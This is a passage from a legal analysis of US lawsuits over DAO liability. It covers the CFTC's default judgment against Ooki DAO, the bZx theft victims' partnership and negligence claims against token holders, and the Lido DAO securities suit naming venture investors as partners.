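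The dissent also argued that the test was arbitrary. Suppose two people hold a DAO's tokens during a period with a single vote, on something unrelated to trading law, and only one of them votes. The voter becomes liable for every violation the DAO commits, perhaps without knowing it, and the other holder does not. Even someone who votes to make the DAO obey the law takes on this risk, so token holders have a clear reason never to vote. This is Mersinger's most persuasive point. Partnership law has an older rule similar to the CFTC's, under which investors in a limited partnership traditionally lost their protection from liability if they took part in running the firm. But that rule depended on taking part in control, and one small holder's vote gives hardly any control.

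Mersinger thought the CFTC should have proposed a rule and invited public comment before deciding who belongs to a DAO. Otherwise, it could have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires proof that a person knew of the wrongdoing and intentionally assisted it. They had set up the DAO to run the same software, announced why, and continued to market it. The CFTC would have held the same two people liable with far less controversy. But to hold anyone else liable this way, it would have had to show what each person knew and did, which is difficult when most voters are known only by their wallet addresses.

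### A lawsuit delivered through a chat window

A court cannot act against a defendant until the plaintiff has formally delivered the lawsuit. The CFTC told Orrick that it had found no address for Ooki DAO and nobody authorised to accept the papers. On 22 September, the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. Five days later it asked Orrick to approve this as alternative service, meaning delivery by unusual means with a court's permission. Orrick (2022) agreed on 3 October in the one-page *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* and treated the DAO as served from 22 September.

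Four outside groups then asked to advise the court as amici curiae, who can submit arguments without being parties to the case. The DeFi Education Fund campaigns for decentralised finance, and LeXpunK is a community of lawyers and software developers. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) are investment firms that back cryptocurrency projects, so they had a financial interest in any rule about who is legally responsible for a DAO. Orrick accepted briefs from all four and treated them as requests to reconsider the order.

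Some of the amici argued that a DAO is a technology, and that suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable. The CFTC replied in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Amicus Curiae Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that it was suing a group of people who made decisions about some software, not the software itself. Judge Orrick agreed. He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used the keys, and that token holders now controlled the same keys through their votes, so the CFTC could sue them as an organisation. This reasoning depends on there being keys, and Orrick limited it to "this specific case".

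The amici also denied that Ooki DAO was an association under California law, which requires mutual consent and a common lawful purpose. Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund disputed mutual consent because different people cast different votes at different times. Orrick answered that members consent to belonging to a group, not to each of its decisions, and that a holder who did not want a say could sell the tokens. a16z disputed the lawful purpose by citing cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations. Orrick thought the comparison plainly wrong, because running a trading platform is legal if the operator follows the rules.

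The CFTC had defined the DAO as the holders who voted, but Orrick thought that holders who never voted seemed to belong to it as well. He reasoned that neither the complaint nor the amici had given any reason to hold the tokens other than to have a vote. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, since many people buy tokens hoping to sell them for more. Including non-voters would remove the unfairness Mersinger had complained of, but only by exposing them to liability too. However, Orrick was deciding whether the CFTC could serve the DAO, not who would have to pay.

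In a better argument, the amici asked why the CFTC needed to serve papers through a chat box when it had just settled with two people who had created the DAO. At a hearing on 7 December the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and within a week Orrick ordered it to serve them. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them as individuals only, and told the court that neither could vote any more. The only two members the CFTC could name had promised to stay out of all the DAO's activities, which arguably included its defence.

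In the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* of 20 December 2022, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the requests to reconsider. California's rule for serving an association requires delivering the papers to a member chosen by the court and mailing a copy to the association's last known address. Ooki DAO had never had an address, so Orrick used a fallback rule that allows any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. In a 2002 case, a federal appeals court had allowed a plaintiff to serve a business by email because the business had set itself up so that customers could reach it only that way. Orrick thought a chat box and forum were the equivalent for Ooki DAO, and more likely to work than the newspaper notices that courts have long accepted as a last resort.

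There was strong evidence that the DAO had received notice of the lawsuit. Forum users discussed it, the DAO's Twitter account acknowledged the complaint on 28 September, and token holders held a non-binding poll on how to respond. Orrick described the service on Bean and Kistner as an additional precaution. Notice would have been harder to prove if the DAO had had no forum or its members had kept quiet.

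Orrick also thought it fair to treat the DAO as an entity because its software was allegedly operating illegally and "someone must be responsible". The CFTC added that the members had chosen their exposure. They could have set up a legal wrapper when they took over the software, and a16z itself had published guidance warning that a DAO without one has no protection. This argument is reasonable against a founder or an investment firm, but less convincing against a small holder who bought tokens on an exchange and could not have created a company for everyone else.

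The amici warned that the CFTC had designed the case to end in a default, so that nobody would argue the main questions. Orrick replied that if the DAO failed to appear, it would be a "strategic decision". Both predictions proved right when the DAO defaulted. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, said in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that the DAO's members had apparently been unwilling to risk personal liability by defending it. Orrick established that the members knew about the case, but he did not address this reason for staying away.

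### The default judgment, step by step

The court clerk recorded the default, and the CFTC asked for judgment, which the amici opposed. After a hearing, Orrick wanted more information about the court's authority over the DAO and the CFTC's request to have the website taken down. On 8 June 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). Because of the default, Orrick took the complaint's allegations as true.

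Judge Orrick first had to find that the court had personal jurisdiction, or authority over this particular defendant. That normally depends on the defendant's links with the place where the court sits, and Ooki DAO had no office in California or anywhere else. But the Commodity Exchange Act allows a plaintiff to serve a defendant anywhere in the country, and federal appeals judges have held that links with the United States as a whole are enough under such statutes. The CFTC alleged that the DAO offered its software to Americans and that some holders had voted from inside the country. It also filed declarations that Kistner had acted for the DAO in the United States and that Bean had advertised the software on Twitter from there. Orrick called this "more than enough". The same reasoning would apply to most DAOs that have American voters and do not block American users.

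The court next had to decide whether Ooki DAO could break this law at all. The Act applies to any "person", which covers individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. In December Orrick had left for later whether the DAO was liable under the Act. In June he held that the complaint's allegations made the DAO an association under state and federal law, for the reasons given in December, and therefore a person under the Act. He may well be right, since "association" is an ordinary word and Congress put it in the definition. But he had reserved the question for a full argument, then answered it largely by relying on a preliminary ruling, with no defendant in court.

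Orrick then found that the complaint supported all three of the violations it charged. The maximum penalty for each was $214,514.

| What the law requires | What the CFTC alleged about Ooki DAO | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraged trades with the public must take place on a registered exchange | It ran an unregistered platform where anyone with a wallet could make them | $214,514 |
| A firm that solicits such trades and takes deposits must register as a broker | It advertised on its website and social media, accepted collateral and never registered | $214,514 |
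| A broker must check customers' identities and guard against money laundering | It made no checks and advertised the fact | $214,514 |
| Total | | $643,542 |

The amici disputed one fact, whether holders' votes gave them any power over the trading itself. In response, Orrick cited the earlier finding that holders controlled the keys. He also wrote that the founders had "admitted" the unlawful trading in their settlement, but they had settled without admitting or denying anything. The error probably made little difference, since Orrick had other grounds for expecting no serious dispute about the facts, though it shows how a settlement can later be treated as an admission.

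The penalty could have been much larger. The CFTC had alleged that every illegal offer or trade was a separate violation, but it asked for only one penalty under each rule. It had also asked for repayment for customers and for the DAO to give up its gains. Orrick's decision covered an injunction, the penalty and the website, but set no sum for customers.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) permanently bars Ooki DAO from offering the illegal trades, trading commodity contracts itself, or applying for registration with the CFTC, so it cannot return as a licensed exchange. The DAO must remove every web page offering the trades in the United States, including those at ooki.com. American companies that host the site or registered its name must do the same once they learn of the order, and must tell the CFTC about any other Ooki site. The amici objected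 to removing the website because a default judgment may not go beyond what the complaint asked for. Orrick replied that the CFTC had described the site as essential to the business and had asked the court to end the business.

The orders to web companies were probably the most useful part of the judgment, because these companies have addresses and will usually obey a court. But as Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes, the order did not require anyone to shut down the blockchain protocol used for trading. The smart contracts could keep running, and a person with enough technical skill could use them without the website. The order also did not cover hosts outside the United States.

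In a statement from the CFTC (2023), its head of enforcement, Ian McGinley, called the ruling precedent-setting and said the court had held that the DAO broke the law. The court did hold this, but Orrick had declined to adopt the detailed findings of fact that the CFTC drafted, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. The ruling is useful to later plaintiffs mainly as an example of how to serve and sue a DAO.

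### Who owes the $643,542

Ooki DAO is the only debtor in the judgment. The CFTC had asked for an injunction that also covered "all members" who had voted, but Orrick addressed the injunction to the DAO. In November 2022 the CFTC had told the court it was not seeking to recover money directly from token holders. Orrick accepted this and doubted whether the agency could make holders pay, noting that nobody had alleged that individual holders could control the treasury.

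So the court never ruled on the theory that each voter personally owes what the DAO owes, which had alarmed Mersinger. To collect from an ordinary voter, the CFTC would probably have to sue that person and show that the DAO was a profit-making association and that the voter was a member of it. Unlike the DAO, a person sued for the full sum would have strong reason to hire a lawyer and contest the claim.

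Bean and Kistner are in a different position, and the documents do not make clear whether they are liable for the judgment against Ooki DAO. In its reply to the amici, the CFTC wrote that the founders had consented to findings that made them liable, as members, for any future judgment against the DAO. The settlement order does find them personally liable for the DAO's debts, but it also resolves the CFTC's charges against them for what they did as members. A lawyer for the founders could argue that the $250,000 settlement ended the matter, and no court has had to choose between the two readings.

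The DAO's treasury might have paid, but only if holders voted to release the money. Under the CFTC's test, a holder who had never voted before would join the association by voting to pay its penalty, and would risk becoming liable for its other debts. It is unclear whether such a vote took place, whether the government has collected anything, or whether the website closed for good. Law360's page tracking the case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), has only one news story, from 9 June 2023, the day after the judgment. That suggests little further activity in court but is weak evidence about payment.

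### The CFTC after Ooki

The CFTC's next cases of this kind came in September 2023, when it settled with Opyn, ZeroEx and Deridex, three companies that had built trading software on blockchains, over similar violations. Because these were identifiable companies, the CFTC did not need a theory about voters. Mersinger dissented again.

In February 2025 the CFTC's acting chairman, Caroline Pham, announced that the enforcement staff would concentrate on fraud and stop "regulation by enforcement", the practice Mersinger had objected to in 2022. As part of the same change, the CFTC committed in March 2026 to following the SEC's new reading of securities law. That reading does not settle whether a voter in an unregistered DAO owes its debts, and private plaintiffs can still argue that token holders are partners.

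## bZx DAO: theft victims sue the token holders

On 5 November 2021 a thief emptied the trading software of bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, on two of the three blockchains where the software ran. Some of the users who lost money sued in San Diego, arguing that everyone who held the DAO's tokens was a partner in its business and owed them the full amount. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns let part of the case go ahead. The case settled that July, before any court had decided whether the holders were partners.

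### One developer's keys

The thief emailed a bZx developer a Word document. When the developer opened it, a script ran on their personal computer and gave the thief the recovery phrase for the developer's own wallet and two administrator keys. The keys controlled bZx's software on Polygon and Binance Smart Chain, two blockchains that work much like Ethereum.

The thief took the deposits and then, according to the bZx statement quoted in PortSwigger's *BSC and Polygon funds drained*, "upgraded the contract" to take tokens that users had never deposited. A smart contract can take tokens out of a user's wallet only with the user's approval, and many people approve an unlimited amount to avoid approving each deposit separately. If a user had given unlimited approval for a token, deposited 1,000 and kept 4,000 in the wallet, the altered contract could take the 4,000 as well.

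In August 2021 the founders handed over only the Ethereum keys, so changing the software on Ethereum required a vote, and the money there was safe. The victims' *First Amended Complaint* (Gerstein Harrow, 2022) quotes bZx's explanation that the Polygon and Binance deployments, where the losses occurred, "did not have the protection of the DAO". The developer needed the keys to those deployments to maintain the software, and anyone who copied them could change it alone.

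Halborn's *Explained*, an analysis by a security company, reports that the thief took more than $55 million from the platform, the developer and some users. The victims' lawyers said the group they wanted to represent had lost about $40 million.

### Compensation in debt tokens

On 21 November 2021 the token holders approved a compensation plan with no votes against it. People who had lost BZRX, the DAO's own token, got the same number back, although some had to wait. People who had lost anything else got "debt tokens", which the DAO promised to buy back gradually with 30% of its fee income.

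The lawyers estimated that full repayment would take thousands of years at the current rate. Even if the DAO had collected about $400,000 a year, roughly what bZeroX said it collected before the handover, it would have needed more than 300 years to repay $40 million. The treasury had held about $80 million in August, but some of that was BZRX, whose price might well have collapsed if the DAO had sold enough to repay everyone. The plan also gave the best terms to holders of the DAO's voting token.

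### Nineteen victims and one claim

The lawsuit began on 2 May 2022. By late June it had nineteen plaintiffs, all from outside the United States, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each. Gerstein Harrow, their law firm, gave the total as about $1.7 million, although the individual losses it listed add up to about $1.85 million. The nineteen also wanted to sue on behalf of thousands of other victims.

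The victims sued bZx DAO, Ooki DAO and the two founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean. They also sued bZeroX, Leveragebox (the founders' other company, which ran the trading website) and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto GP. They did not sue the thief, whom nobody had identified, or the developer.

The victims' only claim was negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. They argued that the DAO should have supervised its developers and had procedures to stop one person's mistake from costing millions. They also argued that the developer had been careless at work, and that employers are normally liable for such carelessness.

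Negligence suited the case because the victims did not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them or that they had a contract with the token holders. They could instead have sued over the promise on the website's homepage that users need never worry about exchanges "getting hacked or stealing your funds". But they would probably have had to show that each victim had relied on those words, which is difficult with thousands of people. If the DAO was a general partnership and had been negligent, each partner would owe the whole debt.

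### Burns's case for a partnership

In July 2022, the defendants asked Judge Burns to dismiss the case. Burns ruled on the request in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 27 March 2023), and for that ruling he assumed the victims' allegations were true.

The defendants did not appear to dispute that the holders were an association or that the business aimed at profit. They disputed co-ownership, the remaining element of a partnership. Burns found co-ownership plausible because the plaintiffs alleged that holders could propose and vote on decisions such as hiring people and changing the DAO's policies, that the founders had given them the keys to the treasury, and that they could vote to share out the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays a dividend.

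The defendants replied that the votes covered only "a narrow set of parameters" and that holders had never agreed to share losses. Burns answered that someone can be a partner while controlling only part of a business, and that an agreement to share profits normally implies an agreement to share losses.

They also argued that it would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law to give every holder unlimited liability. Burns replied that the partners had chosen not to register a company with limited liability when they took over the software. He then quoted Kistner's remark about giving everything to the community, which appears in the founders' settlement with the CFTC, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner* (2022). The remark is good evidence against Kistner, but it does little to show why a fund or a small buyer held tokens.

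Burns concluded that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner". This went further than the CFTC, which had counted only the holders who voted.

### Does holding a token make someone a partner?

Shareholders also have votes and may receive dividends, but they are not partners because the owners registered a company. If people run the same business without registering one, partnership law applies by default. This is the best argument for Burns's view, and it works well for people who join together to run something.

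The partnership theory works less well for someone who buys a token on an exchange and hopes to sell it for more. The statute requires people to "carry on" a business, and the court in one of the cases Burns cited called taking some part in management "virtually essential". Burns treated a right to vote as enough, even if the holder had never used it. In 2017 the SEC had considered a similar kind of vote and concluded that The DAO's scattered token holders had little real control.

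Burns did not discuss section 16401 of the California Corporations Code, under which a person can normally become a partner only if all the existing partners consent. Token holders sell to strangers without asking the other holders. A court could find that people who issue a freely tradeable token have consented in advance to whoever buys it, but someone would have to argue this, and it is not obviously right.

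The evidence of shared profits was also weak. The victims alleged that holders could pay themselves from the treasury, but not that they had done so. Burns added that holders might share profits through the interest-bearing tokens that bZx gave to people who lent to its pool. But receiving interest does not trigger the statute's presumption that people who share in profits are partners.

Burns did not need such a broad rule. The victims had alleged that Kistner, Bean, Hashed and AGE all took part in the DAO's decisions. Burns inferred from this that they held tokens, and from the tokens that they were partners. He could have inferred directly from their alleged participation that they were partners, which would have given the same result for all four without making every passive holder a partner.

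Commentators mostly repeated the broad version. Frankel (2023) wrote in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* that anyone eligible to vote in 2021 faced liability. This is a fair reading of Burns's reasoning, but no holder had yet been found liable. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* more carefully states that the defendants "could be deemed" partners on the facts the victims alleged. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that not everyone accepts Burns's view.

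### Who stayed in the case

| Defendant | What the victims alleged | What Burns did |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kistner | Co-founder who took part in decisions from San Diego | Let the claim go ahead |
| Tom Bean | Co-founder who took part in decisions and lived in Georgia | Dismissed it, because Bean had too few links with California |
| bZeroX | Created the software and controlled it until August 2021 | Dismissed it, because the company had dissolved before the theft and the victims did not allege that it held tokens |
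| Leveragebox | Ran the trading website | Dismissed it, because the victims did not allege that it held tokens, managed the DAO or shared its profits |
| Hashed International and AGE Crypto GP | Invested in bZx and took part in decisions | Let the claims go ahead |
| bZx DAO and Ooki DAO | Were the partnerships | Made no ruling, because neither had asked for dismissal |

The victims could try again against the three defendants who were dismissed. Still, it is odd that Leveragebox, the company running the website, left the case while two investors stayed in. The victims had based every defendant's liability on membership of the partnership. A claim that Leveragebox itself had been careless would not have depended on whether it held tokens, though the victims would have had to show what it did wrong.

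Bean's exit from the case shows a practical limit of joint and several liability. Burns thought it plausible that Bean was a partner, but held that a court with authority over a partnership does not automatically have authority over each partner. The allegations that Bean knew Kistner lived in California and discussed the business with him there were not enough. The CFTC had not faced this problem against Ooki DAO because its statute required only links with the United States as a whole. Victims using state law may have to sue each partner in a place where that partner has links.

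Hashed and AGE said they were the wrong defendants. Hashed claimed that an unnamed South Korean had bought the tokens. AGE claimed that it had signed an agreement to receive tokens in future, but did not say whether it had received any. Neither gave evidence for this, so Burns kept both in the case and invited either side to request a limited exchange of evidence on the point. The victims had found Hashed partly through its own publicity, in which it boasted of having "supported the team".

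### What a holder owes to users

California courts do not usually allow negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a "special relationship". Judges consider six factors: whether the transaction was meant to affect the victim, whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain the harm is, how closely it follows from the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would prevent future harm. Burns thought all six supported a duty of care. He drew on a 2019 decision in which another judge let a user sue over cryptocurrency stolen from an exchange.

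The defendants argued that bZx differed from an exchange because users kept control of their own assets. Burns found this distinction meaningless when a thief with a developer's keys could take everything. He also thought the victims had alleged specific failures, not just that a theft had happened. bZx had promised security, suffered earlier attacks and already protected its Ethereum version.

Burns wrote that at least one of three thefts from bZx in 2020 had involved phishing, which made the 2021 theft easier to foresee. That detail is shaky, because he relied on a loosely worded allegation and the bZx statement behind it described only a similar attack on "another user". It probably doesn't matter, since phishing is an obvious risk to anyone who keeps such keys on a personal computer.

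The website's terms of use did not help the defendants either. Users never had to click "I agree", and the link to the terms was in small type at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen other links. Burns held that the victims were not bound by terms they had no reason to know about. A DAO whose website makes users accept its terms would have a better defence.

However, Burns found that the DAO owed the duty, and he never said what an individual holder should have done. Hashed and AGE objected that nothing they did had caused the theft, but Burns answered that the victims only had to trace their loss to the partnership. This is ordinary partnership law. Without a partnership, the victims would have needed to show that a particular holder had been careless, for example by knowing about the exposed keys and doing nothing. That might be possible against a founder who had planned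 the handover, but very hard against a small holder.

The holders controlled the software on Ethereum, where nobody lost anything, while a developer controlled it on the two blockchains where the theft happened. According to Law360's *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al*, the defence argued that a founders' company and the website operator were not running the software at the time. The victims answered that the developer worked for the DAO. If so, the holders could presumably have told the developer to hand over the keys, and they had voted in September 2021 to pay for development. A trial would have had to establish who employed the developer and who had decided to leave the handover unfinished.

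### The founder's counterclaim and the settlement

If every holder was a partner, some of the victims might have been partners too. Troutman Pepper's *Plaintiff, Partner, or Neither?* (2022) raised this question six months before the ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers had excluded anyone who had lost only BZRX from their proposed group, but had included people who owned BZRX and had also lost other tokens. There may have been many such people, because bZx gave BZRX to those who lent to its pool. The defendants asked Burns to strike out the group claim for this reason. He refused because it was not clear that any of the nineteen plaintiffs had held BZRX, but said they could ask again if evidence of a conflict emerged.

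Kistner then used the partnership theory against the people suing him. On 24 April 2023 he counterclaimed against the victims under California partnership law, seeking contributions and reimbursement, according to the *Cryptocurrency Litigation and Regulation Tracker* (2025) compiled by Morrison Cohen, the firm that represented him. If the DAO had had 1,000 partners who owed $40 million and shared losses equally, each would have owed $40,000. Eight of the nineteen victims had lost less than that, so any of those eight who turned out to be a partner could have owed more than they lost in the theft.

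The court recorded a settlement on 18 July 2023. Morrison Cohen gives no terms and lists no later ruling, so it is unclear whether the defendants paid anything or whether the settlement covered anyone beyond the nineteen. No judge or jury found that bZx had been negligent, that the DAO was a partnership, or that Kistner or either investor was a partner in it.

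## Lido DAO and Compound DAO: token buyers sue the venture capital investors

Gerstein Harrow, the law firm behind the bZx victims' lawsuit, also sued on behalf of people who had bought a DAO's governance token on an exchange and lost money when its price fell. One case was about Compound DAO, which runs a lending service, and the other was about Lido DAO, which earns rewards for people who own ether. The main defendants were venture capital firms that had bought large amounts of the tokens early. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had argued in the Ooki DAO case without being parties to it, were defendants in both.

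Federal judges in San Francisco let the Compound case go ahead in September 2023 and most of the Lido case in November 2024. By December 2026 no court appeared to have decided whether either DAO was a partnership or whether any investor owed anything.

### The two businesses

Ethereum pays validators to help confirm its transactions. Validators must lock up, or stake, at least 32 ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024, and forfeit some of it if they act dishonestly or incompetently. Vasiliy Shapovalov, Konstantin Lomashuk and Jordan Fish created Lido in 2020 for people who lacked the money or technical skill to stake alone. A user sends ether to a smart contract and receives a token, stETH, that represents the deposit. Lido pools the ether, and holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on which validators stake it. Users keep 90% of the rewards, the validators get 5%, and Lido gets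 5%.

In April 2024 Lido had more than $30 billion staked, and its users were earning about 3.2% a year. Total annual rewards would be a little over $1 billion, and Lido's share about $50 million. Lido used its share to run the business, which had more than 70 employees. By November 2024 token holders had received none of this money, but they could vote to share it out. According to Harrow, Crooks, Lieberman and colleagues' *Amended Complaint* (2024), a member of Lido's treasury committee had written, "You can think of tokens as equity in a startup".

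Compound's software lets people lend digital currencies and borrow them against collateral. Compound Labs, the company of Robert Leshner and Geoffrey Hayes, wrote it and later transferred control to the holders of a token, COMP. Buyers of COMP sued Leshner, Hayes, a16z, Paradigm, Polychain, Bain Capital Ventures, a firm called Gauntlet and the DAO. They alleged that Leshner and Hayes had continued to manage the business through Compound Labs.

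### From a small purchase to a venture fund

Andrew Samuels, who lives in northern California, bought about 132 LDO on the Gemini exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. The tokens probably cost about $300. In December 2023 he sued Lido DAO and four investors on behalf of everyone who had acquired LDO since 16 December 2022.

Samuels argued that LDO was an unregistered security. Under section 12(a)(1) of the US Securities Act, the buyer of an unregistered security can recover the price from the seller, or claim damages after reselling it at a loss. Samuels argued that Lido DAO counted as a seller because it had encouraged people to buy. Samuels also argued that the DAO was a general partnership and its large investors were partners, so each was liable for everything the DAO owed.

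A buyer who makes this claim does not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. A loss on 132 tokens would not justify hiring a law firm, but the combined losses of all buyers could be much larger, since $76 million of LDO changed hands in a single day in December 2023. For example, if the buyers who lost money had paid $500 million in total and resold for $400 million, a court that accepted the whole argument could order Paradigm alone to pay $100 million plus interest.

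The investors were also much easier to sue than the founders. Shapovalov lived in Cyprus and Lomashuk on a remote Australian island territory, and nobody seemed to know where Fish was. All four investment firms had headquarters in California.

If Samuels had argued that every token holder was a partner, as Judge Burns had accepted in the bZx case, the defendants could have replied that LDO buyers ran Lido themselves and so had not bought a security under the Howey test. Samuels therefore argued that Lido's partners were the large holders with the "capacity to meaningfully participate" in its business. On this account, small buyers relied on the large holders' work. The defendants claimed that Samuels had become a partner too and so shared the blame. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because nothing suggested that Samuels had helped to run Lido.

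### A vote to argue that there was nobody to sue

Lido's token holders had hired a general counsel, Eric Hill, at $250,000 a year plus options on LDO. Samuels's lawyers emailed and messaged Hill and posted the lawsuit on Lido's public forum, but nobody answered. They then asked Chhabria to record a default or approve alternative service, as they announced on the forum in *Notice of Motion for Entry of Default Against Lido DAO* (2024). On 27 June 2024 he approved alternative service and treated the DAO as served that day, according to their later post, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* (2024). The DAO had fourteen days to respond.

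Lido (2024) asked token holders on 2 July how the DAO should respond to the lawsuit. The proposal pointed out that the investment firms were defending only themselves and denied belonging to the DAO, so they might win with arguments that left Lido to face the case alone. It also warned of a default judgment like the one against Ooki DAO, which it said had led web companies to take down parts of Ooki's online presence. It also warned that exchanges might stop trading LDO. However, it acknowledged that appearing in court might help to prove that Lido could be a party to a lawsuit.

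The holders approved the plan with 51 million LDO in favour, about 5% of all the tokens created, and none against. They authorised a Delaware company, Dolphin CL, LLC, to file a motion to dismiss, and set aside up to 200,000 DAI (about $200,000) for the work. This meant that no individual had to come forward and admit to holding tokens, which is probably what had kept Ooki DAO's members out of court.

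The proposal stated that Lido DAO was not admitting to being a partnership, an association or any other kind of legal group. Yet to make that argument, its holders had collectively appointed a representative and paid for it with shared money. In court, Dolphin suggested that "unaffiliated LDO token holders" had created it. Chhabria doubted that Dolphin had any right to argue on Lido's behalf, but he left the question open because Samuels was willing to answer its arguments.

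### Software and the people who run it

On 18 November 2024, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss *Samuels v. Lido DAO*.

Dolphin argued that Lido was a set of programs on Ethereum that nobody owned. It said that anyone could copy the free code and start another Lido, and that Lido DAO could not have launched the programs because it was itself just "another smart contract system".

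Chhabria answered that Samuels was suing the organisation that ran one copy of the software, not the code. That organisation allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and employed more than 70 people, which software cannot do by itself. Dolphin replied that the votes were only "polls" and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Chhabria called the second point somewhat circular, since he had to decide whether Lido was a legal entity. He noted that the investment firms "do not have the audacity" to argue that Lido was just software.

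Dolphin's point about copying was true but irrelevant, because somebody who copied Lido's code would not get its $30 billion of deposits, its fee income or its staff. The argument would be much stronger for a program that nobody can change and that pays nobody, but Samuels did not describe Lido that way.

### How strangers could become partners

The investors' stronger objection was that a DAO does not work like a partnership. Anyone can buy LDO, whereas a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others. A partnership normally has to buy out a partner who leaves, but an LDO holder sells the tokens to somebody else.

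Chhabria, unlike Burns, dealt with the consent rule. He held that partners can agree, even by implication, to replace both rules. He thought it reasonable to infer that Lido's founders had done so, because they had designed it to let people join in running it by buying tokens and leave by selling them.

He may well be right about the founders, who obviously wanted people to buy LDO. The inference is weaker for later partners. If the partnership includes only holders with enough tokens to matter, the founders must have tacitly agreed that a buyer would become a partner at some unspecified size of holding. Chhabria recognised this difficulty and suggested that the founders may instead have picked particular investors and sold them large stakes, which would make Paradigm and the others look more like partners. Samuels will need evidence of what the founders intended.

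The investors also objected that nobody had agreed to share Lido's profits and losses. Chhabria relied on a California appeal court decision, *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), which treats profit sharing as evidence of a partnership, not a requirement. To form one, people only have to associate to run a business for profit, which the founders allegedly did when they set up a staking service that kept part of the rewards.

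Dolphin also argued that the founders had chosen another legal form by registering companies in the British Virgin Islands. But those companies ran a website and repeatedly stated in their legal documents that they did not control Lido, so the founders could not easily use them as a legal wrapper. One DAO member had allegedly said that Lido could avoid SEC action because it was fully decentralised and had "no legal entities", which resembles Kistner's remark about giving the bZx software to the community.

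Chhabria did not decide who belonged to the partnership. He thought evidence might show that it included only the founders, or everyone who had voted, or even everyone who held LDO. At this stage, Samuels only needed to allege that some partnership existed and that the firms in court were plausibly members of it.

### Which investors took part

For each firm, Chhabria asked whether Samuels had alleged some part in running Lido, beyond buying tokens.

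| Investor | Purchase | Alleged part in running Lido | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, a tenth of the supply, in April 2021 | Its staff influenced and guided Lido's development, and one person worked for both | Stays in the case |
| a16z | $70 million of LDO about a year later | It announced that it would take part in governance and gave an opinion on what Lido should focus on | Stays in the case |
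| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | It voted its tokens in favour of selling more LDO to itself | Stays in the case |
| Robot Ventures | An unknown part of a sale of 30 million LDO | Lido called it a strategic partner and praised its expertise | Dismissed |

The evidence so far against Paradigm and a16z is weaker than Chhabria's ready acceptance of the claims suggests. The statement that Paradigm had guided Lido came from a blog post by another investment firm, Mint Ventures. A more useful allegation concerns someone known as Hasu, who worked for both Paradigm and Lido. When a holder proposed in February 2022 that Lido get LDO listed on exchanges, Hasu replied that venture firms would soon be free to sell their tokens and would probably arrange listings "because it is in their own best interest".

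Samuels had mostly alleged that a16z promised to take part. The firm had said it would contribute to Lido "as both a staker and governance participant", and Chhabria considered this together with the size of its purchase and the one opinion. At a trial, a16z could produce its voting record, which might show a lot of activity or almost none.

Chhabria called Dragonfly "a closer call". In July 2022 Lido proposed to sell LDO to Dragonfly and others below the market price to raise money for salaries. Dragonfly voted for the sale after the Lido team suggested it, and wrote on the forum that it was "looking forward to being more active in governance". Small holders objected, but the sale went ahead with minor changes.

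This vote is good evidence that Dragonfly had some power over Lido. But in the same post Dragonfly described its earlier support as limited to strategy calls and specific requests from Lido's team, which a defence lawyer can present as normal investor support for a start-up. Chhabria also relied on a statement that Dragonfly was "uniquely positioned" to help with governance, which he attributed to Dragonfly. According to the *Amended Complaint*, the words came from Lido's proposal, and Lido had used the same phrase about Paradigm, so it was probably a stock compliment.

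Robot Ventures managed the investments of Leshner, the co-founder of Compound, and Tarun Chitra. Chitra had praised Lido as one of the rare projects to "securitize something prelaunch". But this praise did not amount to helping run Lido, and Samuels had not alleged that Robot voted, proposed anything or promised to. Samuels asked Chhabria to infer that Robot had the same role as the other investors because Lido had chosen it for similar reasons. Chhabria refused, but said that Samuels could ask to bring Robot back into the case if evidence of its participation emerged.

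Dragonfly and Robot had argued for a stricter test, under which each partner must have ultimate control of the business. None of the investors controlled Lido alone, so none would have counted as a partner under this test, and neither would most partners in a large law firm. Chhabria found no such rule in California law, which requires that the partners control the business together and that each have a right to take part.

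Samuels has some evidence for joint control. Lido's founders and early investors allegedly held most of the LDO. In July 2022 holders voted 99.81% to 0.19% against a proposal to limit Lido's share of the staking market, although more than 40% of the wallets that voted had supported it. A few large wallets must have decided the result. The figures do not show who owned those wallets or whether the owners had agreed on anything.

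### Buying on an exchange and suing the DAO

Even if Lido was a partnership, it had not transferred any tokens to Samuels, who bought them from an unknown seller on Gemini. Section 12(a)(1) applies only to someone who "offers or sells" a security, so Samuels needed a broad definition of a seller.

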